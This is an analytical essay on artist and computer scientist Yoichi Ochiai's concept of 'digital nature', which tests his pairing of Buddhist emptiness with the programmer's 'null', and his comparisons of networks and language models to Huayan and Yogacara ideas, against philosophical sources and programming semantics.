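# Yoichi Ochiai's use of Buddhist ideas and "null" to describe computation and AI

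## Ochiai, digital nature and the Buddhist idea of emptiness

Yoichi Ochiai (born 1987) is a Japanese media artist and computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba. He directs a research centre there, heads the company Pixie Dust Technologies, and produced one of the pavilions at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Since 2015 he has argued that computers are becoming part of the natural environment, and he calls the result "digital nature" (計算機自然). To explain it he draws on the Daoist classic Zhuangzi and on Buddhism, especially the teaching of emptiness, which he connects to "null", the programmer's marker for a missing value. According to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Yoichi Ochiai*, he treats "philosophical propositions as things to be built", so he expresses these ideas in devices and buildings as well as in books.

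### Pictures made of matter

The idea began with Ochiai's doctoral work on acoustic levitation, in which ultrasound holds small particles in mid-air and a computer moves them by changing the sound field. Enough particles in the right places form a visible figure. Ochiai had wanted to make "something that is both imagery and matter", as he recalled in *A Fulfilling Life in Harmony with Digital Nature*, an August 2025 interview with the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research (TIAR). SIGGRAPH, the main conference on computer graphics, accepted the system in 2014 under the name Pixie Dust. A companion project, Fairy Lights, used ultrashort laser pulses to make points glow in empty air and computed holograms to arrange the points into shapes.

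In 2015 Ochiai took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo, joined Tsukuba as an assistant professor and named his new laboratory "digital nature". The phrase was public by 5 September, when he gave the talk *Towards Digital Nature* (2015) at the Ars Electronica festival in Austria. It was also the title of the last chapter of his first book on the subject, *魔法の世紀* (2015) ("The Century of Magic"), which came out that November. In the book he called the twentieth century, with its mass media, the century of the image. He called the present one the century of magic, because computers are everywhere and hardly anyone understands how they work. People use smartphones for what they can do, much as the first humans used fire without understanding it.

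Ochiai published a second book, *デジタルネイチャー 生態系を為す汎神化した計算機による侘と寂*, in June 2018. The title refers to an ecosystem of computers that have become "pantheistic", and to wabi and sabi, the Japanese terms for the beauty of plain things and the beauty of worn things.

### What Ochiai means by digital nature

In a column for Japan's main computing society, *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* ("From Ubiquitous to Digital Nature"), Ochiai (2017) gave an early, compact definition of digital nature as the stage after ubiquitous computing. He compared it with the "calm technology" of the American computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wanted computers to recede into the background of daily life. Ochiai expected a more drastic change, in which people would no longer be able to tell the virtual from the material, or a human from a bot, or say in which form a given piece of data was appearing. He saw this as a move away from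 human-centredness, towards a hybrid of people and machines.

His research centre, which opened in June 2020, describes digital nature more mechanically, as the environment that a loop between computers and nature keeps rebuilding. According to the University of Tsukuba's page introducing the centre, *デジタルネイチャー開発研究センター* (2021), computers first produce artefacts that people can hardly distinguish from natural things, such as a butterfly image floating in the air or a printed material. These artefacts then interact with the natural environment, and the results become data again, which is used to make the next artefacts.

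By the 2025 interview, Ochiai had shifted his emphasis to asking people to see computers as part of a new natural environment and not merely as tools. He compared this environment to the Japanese countryside, which city people find "rich in nature" even though farmers made it by altering the land. He thinks people don't yet regard digital society in the same way. He also pointed out that the mass of human-made objects overtook the mass of all living things around 2020. This supports his argument less than he suggests, because most of that mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, and very little of it is computing hardware.

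The 2017 definition concerns what an observer can tell apart, while the 2025 definition concerns what surrounds the observer. The later definition is easier to defend, and it can be true where the earlier one is false. Someone who spots every bot, for example, still relies on computers for money, maps and medicine.

In *万博を終えて* ("After the Expo"), an essay signed on 22 December 2025, Ochiai (2026) went further and wrote of an intuition that nature is computation and computation is nature. Neither the feedback loop nor the countryside comparison supports that much, since engineers can measure and simulate a river even if the river is not a computation. But the sentence's structure is familiar to Japanese readers because the best-known line in the Heart Sutra also equates two things in both directions.

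### Emptiness

The Heart Sutra is a very short scripture of Mahāyāna Buddhism, the main branch in East Asia, where Buddhists chant it often. Its speaker is Avalokiteśvara, the bodhisattva of compassion (a bodhisattva is a being on the way to becoming a Buddha). He says that form is emptiness and emptiness is form (色即是空, 空即是色).

"Form" here translates the Sanskrit *rūpa*, which means material things, including the human body, rather than shape. Buddhists analyse a person into five components: form, sensation, perception, intellect and consciousness. The sutra describes all five as empty. The character for form, 色, is also the ordinary word for colour, which can mislead translators. The English text for one of Ochiai's exhibitions has "color" here instead of "form".

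The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nāgārjuna* explains emptiness as the absence of *svabhāva*, usually translated as "inherent existence", which means existence that depends on nothing else. Nāgārjuna, an Indian monk of about 150 to 250 CE, built his philosophy on denying that anything exists in this way. Earlier Buddhist schools had held that shoes and ships are real only because people group their parts together and name them, but that the elementary constituents of things exist in their own right. Nāgārjuna denied this of the constituents too. On his account, things depend on their parts, their causes and the mind that picks them out, and none of these chains of dependence ends in something that exists independently.

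Akio Kaneyama's *「空（くう）」という自由* ("The Freedom Called Emptiness", 2018) takes an example from the Vietnamese teacher Thich Nhat Hanh, who finds a cloud in a sheet of paper because without clouds there would be no rain, without rain no trees, and without trees no paper. The sheet also depends on its parts, since pulling its fibres apart destroys it even though every fibre remains. It depends on its users too, because it is a sheet of paper only to creatures that write and wrap things, and to a silverfish it is food. Nothing in the paper exists independently of these causes, parts and users, and "emptiness" refers to this lack of independent existence.

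The paper still takes ink and can still cut a finger, so "emptiness" describes how the paper exists. The second half of the sutra's line, "emptiness is form," makes the same point, because the word does not refer to a separate void behind the paper.

Kaneyama contrasts the example of the cloud and the paper with a Japanese proverb in which the wind blows and, many steps later, the bucket-maker gets rich. In the proverb, each event causes the next, whereas he takes cloud and paper to depend on each other within a whole that exists all at once. He then moves quickly to the Huayan Buddhist teaching that each thing contains every other. The example shows that a sheet of paper depends on a great many things, but he would need a further argument to show that it depends on everything.

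Nāgārjuna linked emptiness to causes in a single verse. In the English version on the *Nagarjuna* page of the blog Buddhism: The Way of Emptiness, it begins, "It is dependent origination that we call emptiness." Dependent origination is the arising of things from causes and conditions. The verse can equate it with emptiness, though the two sound like opposites, because no cause could make or alter a thing with a wholly independent nature. Kaneyama concludes that without emptiness the world would be frozen, with no growth or decline.

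Critics since ancient India have called the doctrine of emptiness nihilism. They argue that if shoes and ships reduce to elements, and the elements have no independent reality either, nothing is left. Nāgārjuna's school answers that these critics still assume things need an inherent nature to exist. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the middle path between two errors, the belief that essences are eternal and the belief that they perish with the things that have them. Both beliefs depend on things having essences, and if things have none, there is no essence to preserve or destroy.

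Popular accounts often blur the difference between emptiness and nothingness. An article in the American Buddhist magazine Tricycle starts from the idea that nothing has a permanent form and ends by stating that nothing truly exists. Ochiai does something similar in the December 2025 essay, where he explains 空, emptiness, by putting 無, nothing, in brackets after it.

In Buddhism, emptiness is also meant to release people from suffering, and following the argument for it is not enough to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the case to an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after they have been measured. Buddhist practice aims to change how things look. Kaneyama's example is Eiko Sugimoto, a victim of the mercury poisoning at Minamata, who after years of pain gave up thoughts of revenge, forgave the company responsible and began to pray over human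 sin as her own. He does not equate her change of heart with the sutra's insight, but he thinks emptiness is about this sort of change. Ochiai's definitions of digital nature include no such change, and a person can live in a world full of computers and remain as attached and unhappy as before.

### How the Asian vocabulary came in

The 2017 column contains no Buddhist term. The vocabulary came in the following year, and largely through exhibitions:

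- April to June 2018: Ochiai showed fifteen works at the GYRE gallery in Tokyo. The Japanese title, in the record of his laboratory, Digital Nature Group's *落合陽一、山紫水明 ∽ 事事無碍 ∽ 計算機自然* (2018), includes 事事無碍, the Huayan phrase for the unobstructed mingling of all things. The English title has "End to End Transformation of Material Things" in its place, which sounds more like Zhuangzi. In conversation with Saito (2018), in *Interview with Yoichi Ochiai*, he talked about lenses, dolphin calls and the wabi and sabi of mackerel skin, and left the Huayan phrase alone.
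- 2023: at a folk-craft museum in Takayama he combined Shingon, a Japanese school of esoteric Buddhism, with object-oriented programming. The exhibition text, the Yoichi Ochiai Official Portfolio's *Digital Nature, Existence from null to null*, introduces "null" as his computational way of writing emptiness.
- 2024: for an exhibition marking the 1,150th anniversary of the Shingon temple Daigoji, Ochiai, in *滑らかなオントロジーと共鳴するオブジェクト* ("Smooth Ontology and Resonating Objects"), likened large language models to a collective "storehouse consciousness", the layer of mind that in one Buddhist school keeps the traces of past experience.
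- 2025: the Expo pavilion null² stood in Osaka until 13 October. Ochiai (2025), in *null²*, tied its concept to the Heart Sutra, and Ochiai (2025), in *null2*, a separate report, went as far as the subtitle "Digital Nature as a Modern Translation of the Heart Sutra".
- 22 December 2025: he signed the essay that explains why he uses these ideas at all.

Ochiai's undated *Artist Statement* gives Daoism as much weight as Buddhism and treats Zhuangzi's transformation of things as the basis of the works. Over these years, the borrowed words became more central to how Ochiai described his work. In 2018 one of them was used decoratively in a title, and by 2025 he was describing his whole programme as a translation of scripture.

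### Is the fit more than a matter of taste?

In the essay, Ochiai gives a weaker and a stronger version of his reason. The weaker version is that he noticed an Eastern worldview was well suited to interpreting a world in which the line between artificial and natural had dissolved. For example, Huayan's mingling of things reminds him of a network whose end points connect directly to one another. The stronger version is that he based the pavilion on the Heart Sutra because he feels it expresses a universality that necessarily comes with the vision of digital nature, not out of personal preference.

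Other artists make more modest claims than Ochiai. Yoshio Ikezaki, the ink painter in the Tricycle article, for example, has worked from the same sutra for about twenty-five years and calls the result "my own selfish, personal interpretation".

The modest version holds up fairly well. The levitated picture, for example, lasts only while the ultrasound is on, the particles hang in place and somebody sees a figure in them. There is no good answer to whether it is really an image or really matter. A follower of Nāgārjuna would reply that the question assumes a fixed nature the picture never had. That reply describes the picture more exactly than the word "illusion" does.

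But the same philosopher would also call a brick empty. The doctrine applies to everything, and applied as much in the second century as it does now, so its fit with digital nature cannot show that computers have changed what nature is. Emptiness also matches the 2017 definition badly, because that definition depends on whether people can tell two things apart. People can tell a cloud from a sheet of paper, though both are empty, and two things with separate inner natures could still look identical.

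The order of events also suggests that digital nature does not depend on Buddhist ideas. Ochiai had the devices by 2014, the name "digital nature" by 2015 and a worked-out definition by 2017. He explained the concept again in August 2025, four months before the essay, without using Buddhism.

Then there is his own survey of the field from November 2025, written with Takashi Shimizu of Toyo University. Ochiai and Shimizu (2025), in *Digital Nature Revisited*, do find a "network ontology" in dependent origination. They also begin the family tree with computer graphics, with Ken Perlin's noise function and Benoit Mandelbrot's fractals, and they set other traditions beside the Buddhist and Daoist ones:

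- Islamic ornament, where geometry stands for divine order
- Indigenous worldviews in which rivers and stones have agency
- the French philosophers Michel Serres and Gaston Bachelard
- Leibniz, whose monads each reflect the entire universe from their own point of view

Leibniz's monads could replace Huayan in much of Ochiai's account. The survey also acknowledges that "digital nature" is still an ambiguous term, which some people treat as a marketing label. That ambiguity makes it easy to fit the term to a philosophy such as Huayan or Leibniz's.

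Ochiai could answer that if the idea that things exist through their relations is universal, we should expect to find it in many traditions. That is fair, but it makes the Heart Sutra only one of several ways to express the idea. His better reasons for choosing the sutra are local. He was building in Osaka, in deliberate reply to Taro Okamoto's Tower of the Sun from the 1970 Expo, for a public that largely knows the sutra by ear. To establish the bolder claim, he would need to show that the Buddhist idea led him to make or predict something that the engineering definition alone would not have suggested.

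## The Heart Sutra rewritten with "null"

In his essay of December 2025, Ochiai quotes the best-known line of the Heart Sutra and then repeats it with one word changed.

| | Original | Word by word | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Sutra | 色即是空、空即是色 | form / none other than / is / emptiness, emptiness / none other than / is / form | Form is emptiness, emptiness is form |
| Ochiai | 色即是ヌル、ヌル即是色 | form / none other than / is / null, null / none other than / is / form | Form is null, null is form |

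ヌル, pronounced "nuru", is "null" in katakana, the script for foreign words, so it stands out among the Chinese characters. Ochiai leaves the grammar unchanged. He calls the change 翻案, a Japanese term for adapting a novel or play to a new setting. He claims less with this term than with "Modern Translation", in the subtitle of his report from the same year, because an adaptation, unlike a translation, is free to alter the meaning.

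After the new line, he writes that information in digital nature rearranges itself faster than people can perceive, and that everything appears and vanishes in an instant. This describes impermanence, the Buddhist teaching that nothing lasts, rather than emptiness. Emptiness makes such change possible, but it doesn't depend on speed, so a granite boulder is as empty as a flickering pixel.

### Null in mirrors, tea rooms and wood

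Ochiai had the word "null" before he used it to rewrite the line from the Heart Sutra. The Expo's organisers announced the pavilion's name, null², in April 2022. In a concert statement of May 2023, Ochiai still used the traditional word, 空, when he wrote that the objects through which people grasp the world arise from emptiness and return to it.

The earliest dated version of the rewritten line belongs to two sculptures that Ochiai showed in 2023 at Kiyoharu Art Village, in a small museum designed by Tadao Ando. *null^1.6180025* (Ochiai, 2023) gives the line as ヌル即是色色即ヌル, which puts null first and omits the character for "is" from the second half. The page gives a year but no month, and he may well have used the line in earlier talks. Readers who don't know the Japanese will miss the allusion in the page's English version, "null is color, color is null".

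The sculpture has a skin of stretchable mirror film that changes shape in response to its surroundings, and it served as a prototype for the pavilion. In *Digitalization of the null^1.6180025*, Ochiai (2023) describes its companion, an array of bright LEDs that reacts to the sound in the room. The two pieces also respond to each other, and he calls the result an interconnection of emptiness. This describes the mirror well, because the film has no image of its own, and what a visitor sees in it depends on the room, the bend of the film and where the visitor is standing. The effect does not depend on the idea of a missing value.

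In the same year he put null into the title of his exhibition at the Kusakabe Folk Crafts Museum in Takayama, ヌル即是計算機自然, "null is digital nature". In the exhibition text on the Yoichi Ochiai Official Portfolio, null is a computational 梵字, a Sanskrit letter, and a compression of the sutra's whole line. Shingon Buddhists use such letters to stand for buddhas, so one character can bring a buddha to mind for someone who knows what it stands for. "Compression" is less apt, because software can expand a compressed file, but nobody could recover "form is emptiness" from "null" without already knowing what Ochiai meant.

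The following year, Ochiai built a tea room called Null-an from a Fresnel lens (a thin, ridged lens), wood and mirror film. It frames the city outside and makes the view appear to bend and move. Its subtitle, 騒即是寂∽寂即是騒, "noise is silence, silence is noise", again follows the sutra's grammar. Ochiai compares the pair to a figure and its background, with silence coming out of noise and noise out of silence. This pairing is closer to Nāgārjuna's thought than the line about null is, because each term depends on the other.

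Ochiai's statement for the tea room also contains the rewritten line, with the missing "is" restored. He uses it to describe "us", the people who have found a universe in a single flower, and wants them to build meaning from their own culture rather than defer to Western philosophy. "Null" is an odd choice for that purpose, since it is a European word that programmers everywhere use. The English version of the statement omits "null" and reverts to "form is emptiness, emptiness is form".

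Two other works from 2024 treat null more playfully:

- For his next Kusakabe exhibition, Ochiai imagined a god of null. If the first god in the *Kojiki*, Japan's oldest chronicle, is the god of existence, he reasoned, then a god of null may be close by. The pairing makes null the opposite of existence, which emptiness is not.
- A second tea room, of safflower-dyed silk from Yamagata, has the name Null-Beni-An. It combines null, the "new" in the silk maker's surname, Nitta, and *beni*, the safflower. Ochiai admits that the name is "half a pun" (半分駄洒落). He also gave it a French title, "Nouvelle Néant", and *néant* means nothingness.

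The admission is a useful warning against finding a doctrine in every "null" he writes. He picks the word partly for its sound.

The 2025 wood carving null-e has another punning name, from null and *nue*, a monster in old Japanese tales with a monkey's head, a tiger's body and a snake's tail. The 276 characters of the Heart Sutra cover the carving's surface, and its forehead has a sign for null in the style of a Sanskrit letter. Ochiai explains the sign as emptiness reinterpreted as the "undefined" null of computer science. The body still carries the sutra's word for emptiness, 空, so the null on the forehead is more like a commentator's note on that word than a replacement for it.

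### Null in programming

Programmers use null in more than one way. Suppose an address book has a record for each person, with a field for an emergency contact. The field holds a reference, which the program uses to find that contact's record. Aya's field refers to Ben's record. Ben has named nobody, so his field holds null.

To look up the phone number of Aya's contact, the program follows the reference and finds Ben's number. Ben's contact is null, so in many programming languages, trying to look up that contact's number stops the program with an error. A careful programmer therefore makes the program check for null first. The check is easy because null is a definite value here. In Java, for example, comparing null with null gives "true".

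Databases treat null differently. Suppose a table of birthdays has no entry for Ken or for Yui. In SQL, the standard database language, both entries are NULL, even though both people have birthdays. If someone asks whether Ken and Yui have the same birthday, the database compares NULL with NULL, and the result is "unknown" rather than "true" or "false". The pair is therefore left out of a search for people with the same birthday and also out of a search for people with different birthdays.

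Ben's null means there is no contact, while Ken's NULL means his birthday is unknown. Some languages have a separate marker for a value that hasn't been set. JavaScript, which runs in web browsers, has "undefined" as well as "null". A variable is undefined if it exists but hasn't been given a value.

In the December essay, Ochiai defines null as the programming term for "does not exist", which fits Ben's missing contact. For a platinum print of the brushed words "null is digital nature", however, Ochiai explains null as "undefinedness" (未定義性) and emptiness as a state in which the border between existence and non-existence has dissolved.

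He showed that print in the summer of 2025, some months before he signed the essay, so he did not simply replace a rough definition with a better one. His 2025 paper on the pavilion has the same mixture. In one passage Ochiai writes that life emerges from "nothingness" and returns to it, and in another he describes emptiness as the denial of any fixed, substantial self.

### Is form null?

Ochiai does not test his line against cases like the address book. The objections these cases raise come from comparing the programmer's definition with Nāgārjuna's, not from Ochiai or a Buddhist critic.

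If null means "does not exist", both halves of the line fail. "Form is null" would mean that a sheet of paper, like Ben's emergency contact, does not exist, when in fact the paper is there. "Null is form" is worse, since it would mean that a missing contact is a material thing.

In the Buddhist sense, an address book with every field filled in is just as empty as one with nulls. Null is empty because it depends on a programming language and on people who agree what it means, but the same is true of the number seven, so this dependence doesn't make null a better symbol of emptiness.

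"Undefined" is a better match. An undefined variable has a name and a place in the program but no settled value, which is at least a little like a thing that is present without a fixed nature. The likeness is limited because someone can settle the value at any time. Once Ken's birthday is in the table, the entry is as definite as any other. A sheet of paper, however, can have an exact weight, size and colour and still be empty of inherent existence.

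The larger omission is dependent origination, which Nāgārjuna equated with emptiness. Things are empty because they depend on other things, and calling a variable undefined leaves out that dependence.

"Form is null" is a fair one-line summary of what Nāgārjuna denied if we read it as short for "form has null where people expect an essence". A record for the sheet of paper might have fields for its fibres, its maker, its reader and its "inherent nature". Nāgārjuna would agree that there is nothing to put in the last field.

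It still covers only half of Nāgārjuna's view. To represent the other half, the remaining fields would have to refer to other records, such as those for trees, rain, a paper mill and a person who can read. Those records would also be made of references, and no chain of references would end in a record that stood alone. Null can't express this, because a null reference leads to no other record. Nāgārjuna would probably also object to the "inherent nature" field, since an unfilled field suggests that something could have filled it.

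### The tetralemma

Ochiai titled his 2025 exhibition at the Kusakabe museum "The Tetralemma of Null". It ran from 28 June to 15 September, according to Tokyo Art Beat's *Yoichi Ochiai "Tetralemma of Null"* (2025), and Pen's *Yoichi Ochiai, the artist behind the media art pavilion at World Expo* describes it as a solo retrospective. It included the carving null-e and the platinum print.

A tetralemma is a set of four possible positions on a question. For example, a thing might exist, not exist, both exist and not exist, or neither exist nor not exist. Ancient Indian philosophers argued in this form, and Nāgārjuna usually rejected all four positions because he thought each one assumes a thing with a nature of its own.

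Ochiai mostly treats the four positions as conditions that an artwork can show. For a 2025 tea room, he assigns "is" to the tea vessel and "is not" to the projected image. The two meet at a half-transparent surface, and the visitor then senses a place that neither is nor is not. He calls the four positions both a logic and a "spatial profile" whose parts change places over time. An artist can reasonably use them this way, but this keeps all four positions, whereas Nāgārjuna wanted to reject them.

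The tetralemma does not support the claim that null is emptiness, and it counts against the version in which null means "does not exist". That is the position "is not", and a follower of Nāgārjuna rejects all four positions.

The database's "unknown" also doesn't match "neither is nor is not", even though comparing two NULLs gives a result that is neither true nor false. Ken and Yui either share a birthday or they don't, and the result is "unknown" only because the database lacks the information. "Neither is nor is not" is a claim about the thing itself, which more information would not settle.

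Ochiai could reply that he does not mean null in the programmer's sense. In the text for another print in the retrospective, he describes "null-null" as "perpetually shifting between existence and non-existence", which a null in a database or an address book does not do. This meaning would make null easier to equate with emptiness, but only because he has already defined it to resemble emptiness, and he would be taking little more than the word from programming. He also calls null-null the "fluid essence" of digital nature in the same text, but Nāgārjuna's central argument was that things have no essence of any kind.

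Ochiai comes nearest to Nāgārjuna in another 2025 work, *Liquid Universe*, a video on an LED screen that he showed in a pop-up shop in Tokyo. AI-made fragments of signs form and dissolve on the screen, and Ochiai matches what they do to the four positions:

- is: a sign appears
- is not: only its trace remains
- both: two images overlap, as in a double exposure
- neither: the sign's appearance hangs suspended

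At times, he adds, the work discards all four positions, "leaving only conditions behind". He interprets that moment as a glance that suddenly changes the viewer's consciousness, which is very different from Nāgārjuna's thought. But a world in which only conditions remain is close to dependent origination, the part of emptiness that null leaves out. Ochiai describes this world without using the word "null".

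## How humans, machines and data are made continuous

"Null" does not cover how things depend on and turn into one another, so Ochiai draws on three older ideas: Zhuangzi's transformation of things, Huayan Buddhism's non-obstruction between things, and the Yogācāra school's storehouse consciousness. He uses them to connect data with matter, computers with each other, and language models with the people whose writing they were trained on.

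### Zhuangzi's butterfly

The Zhuangzi is traditionally credited to Zhuang Zhou, a Chinese thinker of the fourth century BCE. In one of its stories, Zhou dreams that he is a butterfly, fluttering about as he likes with no idea that he is Zhou. When he wakes, he is unmistakably Zhou again, but he can't tell whether Zhou dreamt of being a butterfly or a butterfly is now dreaming of being Zhou.

People usually remember the story for this doubt, but Zhuangzi then writes that there must be a distinction between Zhou and the butterfly (必有分矣). He calls this the transformation of things (物化).

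Scholars disagree about how important the distinction is. Keiji Hashimoto, in *荘子の胡蝶の夢* ("Zhuangzi's Butterfly Dream"), quotes an earlier interpreter, Fukunaga, who thought that only human judgement separates dream from waking, and that both are part of the one reality Daoists call the Way. Hashimoto counters with another passage from the same chapter, in which people who drink wine in a dream may weep in the morning. While they are dreaming they don't know it, and they may even interpret a dream inside the dream, but they find out when they wake. If the two states were the same, they could not be wrong about which one they were in.

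In his artist statement, Ochiai explains 物化 in brackets as all things changing, having no fixed form and circulating. Zhuangzi's butterfly story doesn't mention circulation, though Ochiai traces the idea to Laozi as well as Zhuangzi. "No fixed form" fits the story better. Aeon's *Essence is fluttering* (2025), for example, reads Zhuangzi as recognising that nobody has an unchanging true self. Ochiai's explanation leaves out the story's distinction between Zhou and the butterfly.

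The English version of the statement translates 物化 as "materialization", which changes the idea. The character 化 means "change", but in modern Japanese it is also used like the English ending "-ization", so a reader can take 物化 to mean "becoming a thing". Zhuangzi described one living creature turning into another. Ochiai is more interested in data turning into matter, and writes in a December 2025 essay that in a world of generative AI, what people dream literally materialises.

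### Printed butterflies

Ochiai's favourite example is the morpho, a blue butterfly. He explains that its name suggests "form" to a Western viewer, and that the butterfly suggests transformation to an Eastern one. Its colour comes from tiny structures on the wing scales that reflect blue light, rather than from a pigment, so a printer that copies the structures also copies the colour.

According to Ars Electronica's *The Form of Digital Nature*, Ochiai exhibited a printed butterfly and a dead one in the same installation. At the GYRE gallery in 2018, he made a similar pair with Yuki Tsuji, an artist in ikebana (Japanese flower arranging). Tsuji arranged a dead sunflower and a dead aloe, and Ochiai added a dead morpho butterfly to finish it. Ochiai built the other arrangement from industrial parts, with printed wings and an electric mechanism to flap them. He told Saito (2018), in *How will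 the Idea of Nature Change as Time goes by?*, that even finely printed wings look like crude fakes until they move. The dead butterfly can't move because its proteins no longer bend.

These works are about resemblance more than transformation. The dead morpho stays where Ochiai put it while the copy flaps nearby, and neither has turned into the other. For another work in the exhibition, Ochiai photographed the skin of a mackerel at very high resolution and printed it on silver foil. He said that printing turns digital data into something physical, but the fish, the file and the foil are separate things that share a pattern. The file still exists after the printing, and it will stay the same while the foil slowly deteriorates, as he hopes it will.

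In a 2025 print, *Liquid Universe: When Computation Unravels into a Butterfly and Gains Mass*, Ochiai puts a computer in Zhou's place and writes of it dreaming of a butterfly. Generative AI produces the butterfly image, which is printed on metal or thick paper. Zhuangzi's puzzle requires someone who wakes up and cannot tell which life was the dream, but nobody is in that position here, since the viewer knows where the picture came from.

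Ochiai's themes leave more room for the distinction between data and matter than his bracket does. One of them is a "longing for mass", which he also gives in German as *Sehnsucht nach Masse*, and he asks what cannot be converted into data. He would have no reason to long for mass if he thought data and matter had become the same.

Ochiai occasionally makes much stronger claims. For a 2021 work with the bones of a pilot whale, he described digital nature as a fusion of nature with mass and nature without it, where death might no longer mean losing the body. A computer can preserve the shape of the bones, but this does not reverse the whale's death.

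### How each thing contains every other

Huayan Buddhism took shape in China in the sixth to eighth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Huayan Buddhism*, its thinkers started from the Heart Sutra's pairing of form and emptiness but replaced both terms. Dushun (557–640), whom the school honours as its first patriarch, changed the Indian Buddhists' "emptiness" to "principle" (理) and their "form" to "things" (事). By principle he meant the boundless, patterned activity that awakened people experience as reality.

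Dushun compared principle to water and things to waves. A wave has no natural edge, and he held that each wave contains the whole ocean. He admitted that this goes against ordinary ways of thinking. Chengguan (738–839), the fourth patriarch, used the relation between principle and things to explain how things relate to each other:

1. Each thing contains principle and is identical with it.
2. Principle contains all things and is identical with them.
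3. Each thing therefore contains all other things and is identical with them.

The conclusion is 事事無碍, the non-obstruction between things. This follows only if each thing contains the whole of principle. A cup of seawater holds only part of the sea, so we can't conclude that it contains everything in the sea.

Huayan teachers explained the idea with images. In one, the god Indra has a net with a jewel at every crossing, and each jewel reflects all the others, including the reflections in them. Fazang (643–712), the third patriarch, taught ordinary people with halls of mirrors, which Ochiai's Expo pavilion would also use. He argued that a rafter is a rafter only because of its place in a building. If someone took it out, it might become a bench or firewood. The building is nothing more than its parts, so it would not be the same building without the rafter.

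The things in all of these images remain distinct. Dushun's student Zhiyan (602–668) wrote that each thing includes all the others without losing its distinctness. Shigemi Inaga's *華厳経と現代美術* ("The Huayan Sutra and Contemporary Art", 2011) recounts how the Japanese philosopher Toshihiko Izutsu (1914–1993) built his explanation for Western audiences on this point. Izutsu said that things differ even though they have no nature of their own. He explained this by treating a thing as a temporary knot where lines of relation cross. Two knots can differ because their places in the net differ, even if nothing inside them distinguishes them.

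### "End to end"

The title of Ochiai's 2018 exhibition, 山紫水明∽事事無碍∽計算機自然, puts the Huayan phrase 事事無碍 between an expression for beautiful scenery, literally "purple mountains and clear water", and "digital nature". "End to End Transformation of Material Things" looks like a very free translation of 事事無碍, but "end to end" has a specific meaning in machine learning.

In *計算機によって多様性を実現する社会に向けた超AI基盤に基づく空間視聴触覚技術の社会実装*, a set of slides from early 2018 on AI aids for people with disabilities, Ochiai put 事事無碍的 ("in the manner of non-obstruction between things") under the heading "The End to End Transformation of Everything". One person in the slides can move only their right hand and wants a camera to do the driving on outings. Engineers could write rules for recognising obstacles and steering around them. In an end-to-end system, they would instead train a neural network on camera images, each paired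 with the correct steering, so that it goes directly from image to steering.

On another slide, Ochiai seems to match the modern scientific method and end-to-end AI to two Huayan terms. In the scientific method, observation leads to a theory and the theory leads to a device, so it goes from thing to principle to thing (理事無碍). End-to-end AI takes in data and produces a solution, so it goes from thing to thing (事事無碍).

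The match is clever and explains the English title, but it reverses the Huayan argument. Chengguan reached the non-obstruction between things through principle, and he thought meditators needed insight into principle before they could have insight into how things contain each other. Ochiai gets from thing to thing by leaving out the theory. He can do so only because 理 now means a scientific theory, which people write down and can sometimes do without. Chengguan's 理 is the emptiness of everything, including the camera and the steering, so an engineer cannot bypass it.

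Inaga quotes Hitoshi Oshima, a historian of Japanese thought, who complained that Japan embraced Huayan's conclusion about how things relate to one another but almost ignored the process by which a person was supposed to reach it. Oshima published this in 1989, but it fits the slide well.

### Networks

By December 2025 Ochiai had moved from machine learning to networks. He describes a network in which each end point, or "edge", holds highly compressed intelligence and ethics, and he likens this network to Huayan's mingling of things. The edge is the outer part of a computer network, where phones and sensors are, away from the large central servers.

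A direct connection between two edges is much weaker than Huayan containment. If Aya's phone sends a photograph to Ben's, Ben's phone contains a copy of the photograph, not Aya's phone. Ben's phone would still be a phone if Aya switched hers off for good, whereas in Fazang's example, a rafter stops being a rafter when it is removed from the building. Most phones also never exchange anything with most others, while every jewel in Indra's net reflects all the others.

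*The Chinese Buddhist schools*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a weaker reading of Huayan, in which the non-obstruction of all events means that everything is causally related to everything else. A worldwide network comes closer to this, since a message can in principle affect any device on it. Izutsu, however, denied that in Huayan, things come into existence through cause and effect in any sense.

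Ochiai's remark about compressed intelligence is the stronger part of his comparison with Huayan. A language model small enough for a phone has learned from an enormous number of pages, so one small object carries traces of many others. But Huayan containment has to go both ways, and *The Tale of Genji* does not depend on a language model, even if the model depends on it.

### Language models as a storehouse

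The Yogācāra school, which arose in India, taught that only mental states exist and that no separate self has them. Its philosophers had to explain how one experience could affect another years later. They proposed a storehouse consciousness (阿頼耶識), in which each experience leaves a "seed" that ripens into later experience. Someone who often loses their temper, for example, plants seeds that make the next outburst more likely.

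Ochiai first connected this idea with large language models in the 2023 concert statement, after talking with them day and night for about two months. Ochiai compared the relation between the two to the interplay between learning and recollection. In the 2024 statement for the Daigoji exhibition at the Nakanoshima Museum of Art in Osaka, Ochiai called language models humanity's "collective" storehouse consciousness.

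He also has his own term, "phantom resonance", for the way in which AI echoes what past people knew. The Yoichi Ochiai Official Portfolio presents it as his interpretation of language models and of diffusion models, which generate images. He has defined it in at least three ways:

- Ochiai, in *Phantom Resonance*, the text for an installation of forgotten old tools at Daigoji, describes language models as a resonating body for human thought and mantras as a resonating body on a spiritual level. Phantom resonance arises where the two meet.
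- In the 2024 statement, language models embody it without any mantras.
- For a mandala print of 2025, Ochiai connects it with folklore. People have always produced monsters and myths by resonating with the knowledge of earlier generations, he writes, and computers now allow a new version of this.

The 2025 definition is the most useful because it compares a language model with something people already do. Like a storyteller who makes up a new ghost story from old ones, a language model doesn't repeat any single source.

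For the 2024 exhibition, Ochiai expressed the idea with an old black rotary telephone through which visitors could talk with a language model. He said it allowed dialogue across time and blurred the line between self and other. Although a telephone suggests a particular person at the other end, perhaps a dead one, the model's answers draw on the writing of a great many people and do not put the visitor in contact with any of them.

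Another exhibit, the "Object-Oriented Bodhisattva", was an AI-designed figure made of many tiny objects that together formed a smooth surface. In object-oriented programming, programmers build software from separate units, each with its own data and operations. The figure shows how separate units can look continuous from a distance, even though they remain visible up close.

### Mandalas and latent space

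Ochiai also sees a structural similarity between language models and mandalas, the diagrams in which esoteric Buddhists arrange buddhas and bodhisattvas around a centre. A language model converts words and passages into lists of numbers, which serve as coordinates in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions that researchers call a latent space. Words and passages with similar meanings tend to be near each other, so "cat" is closer to "kitten" than to "treaty".

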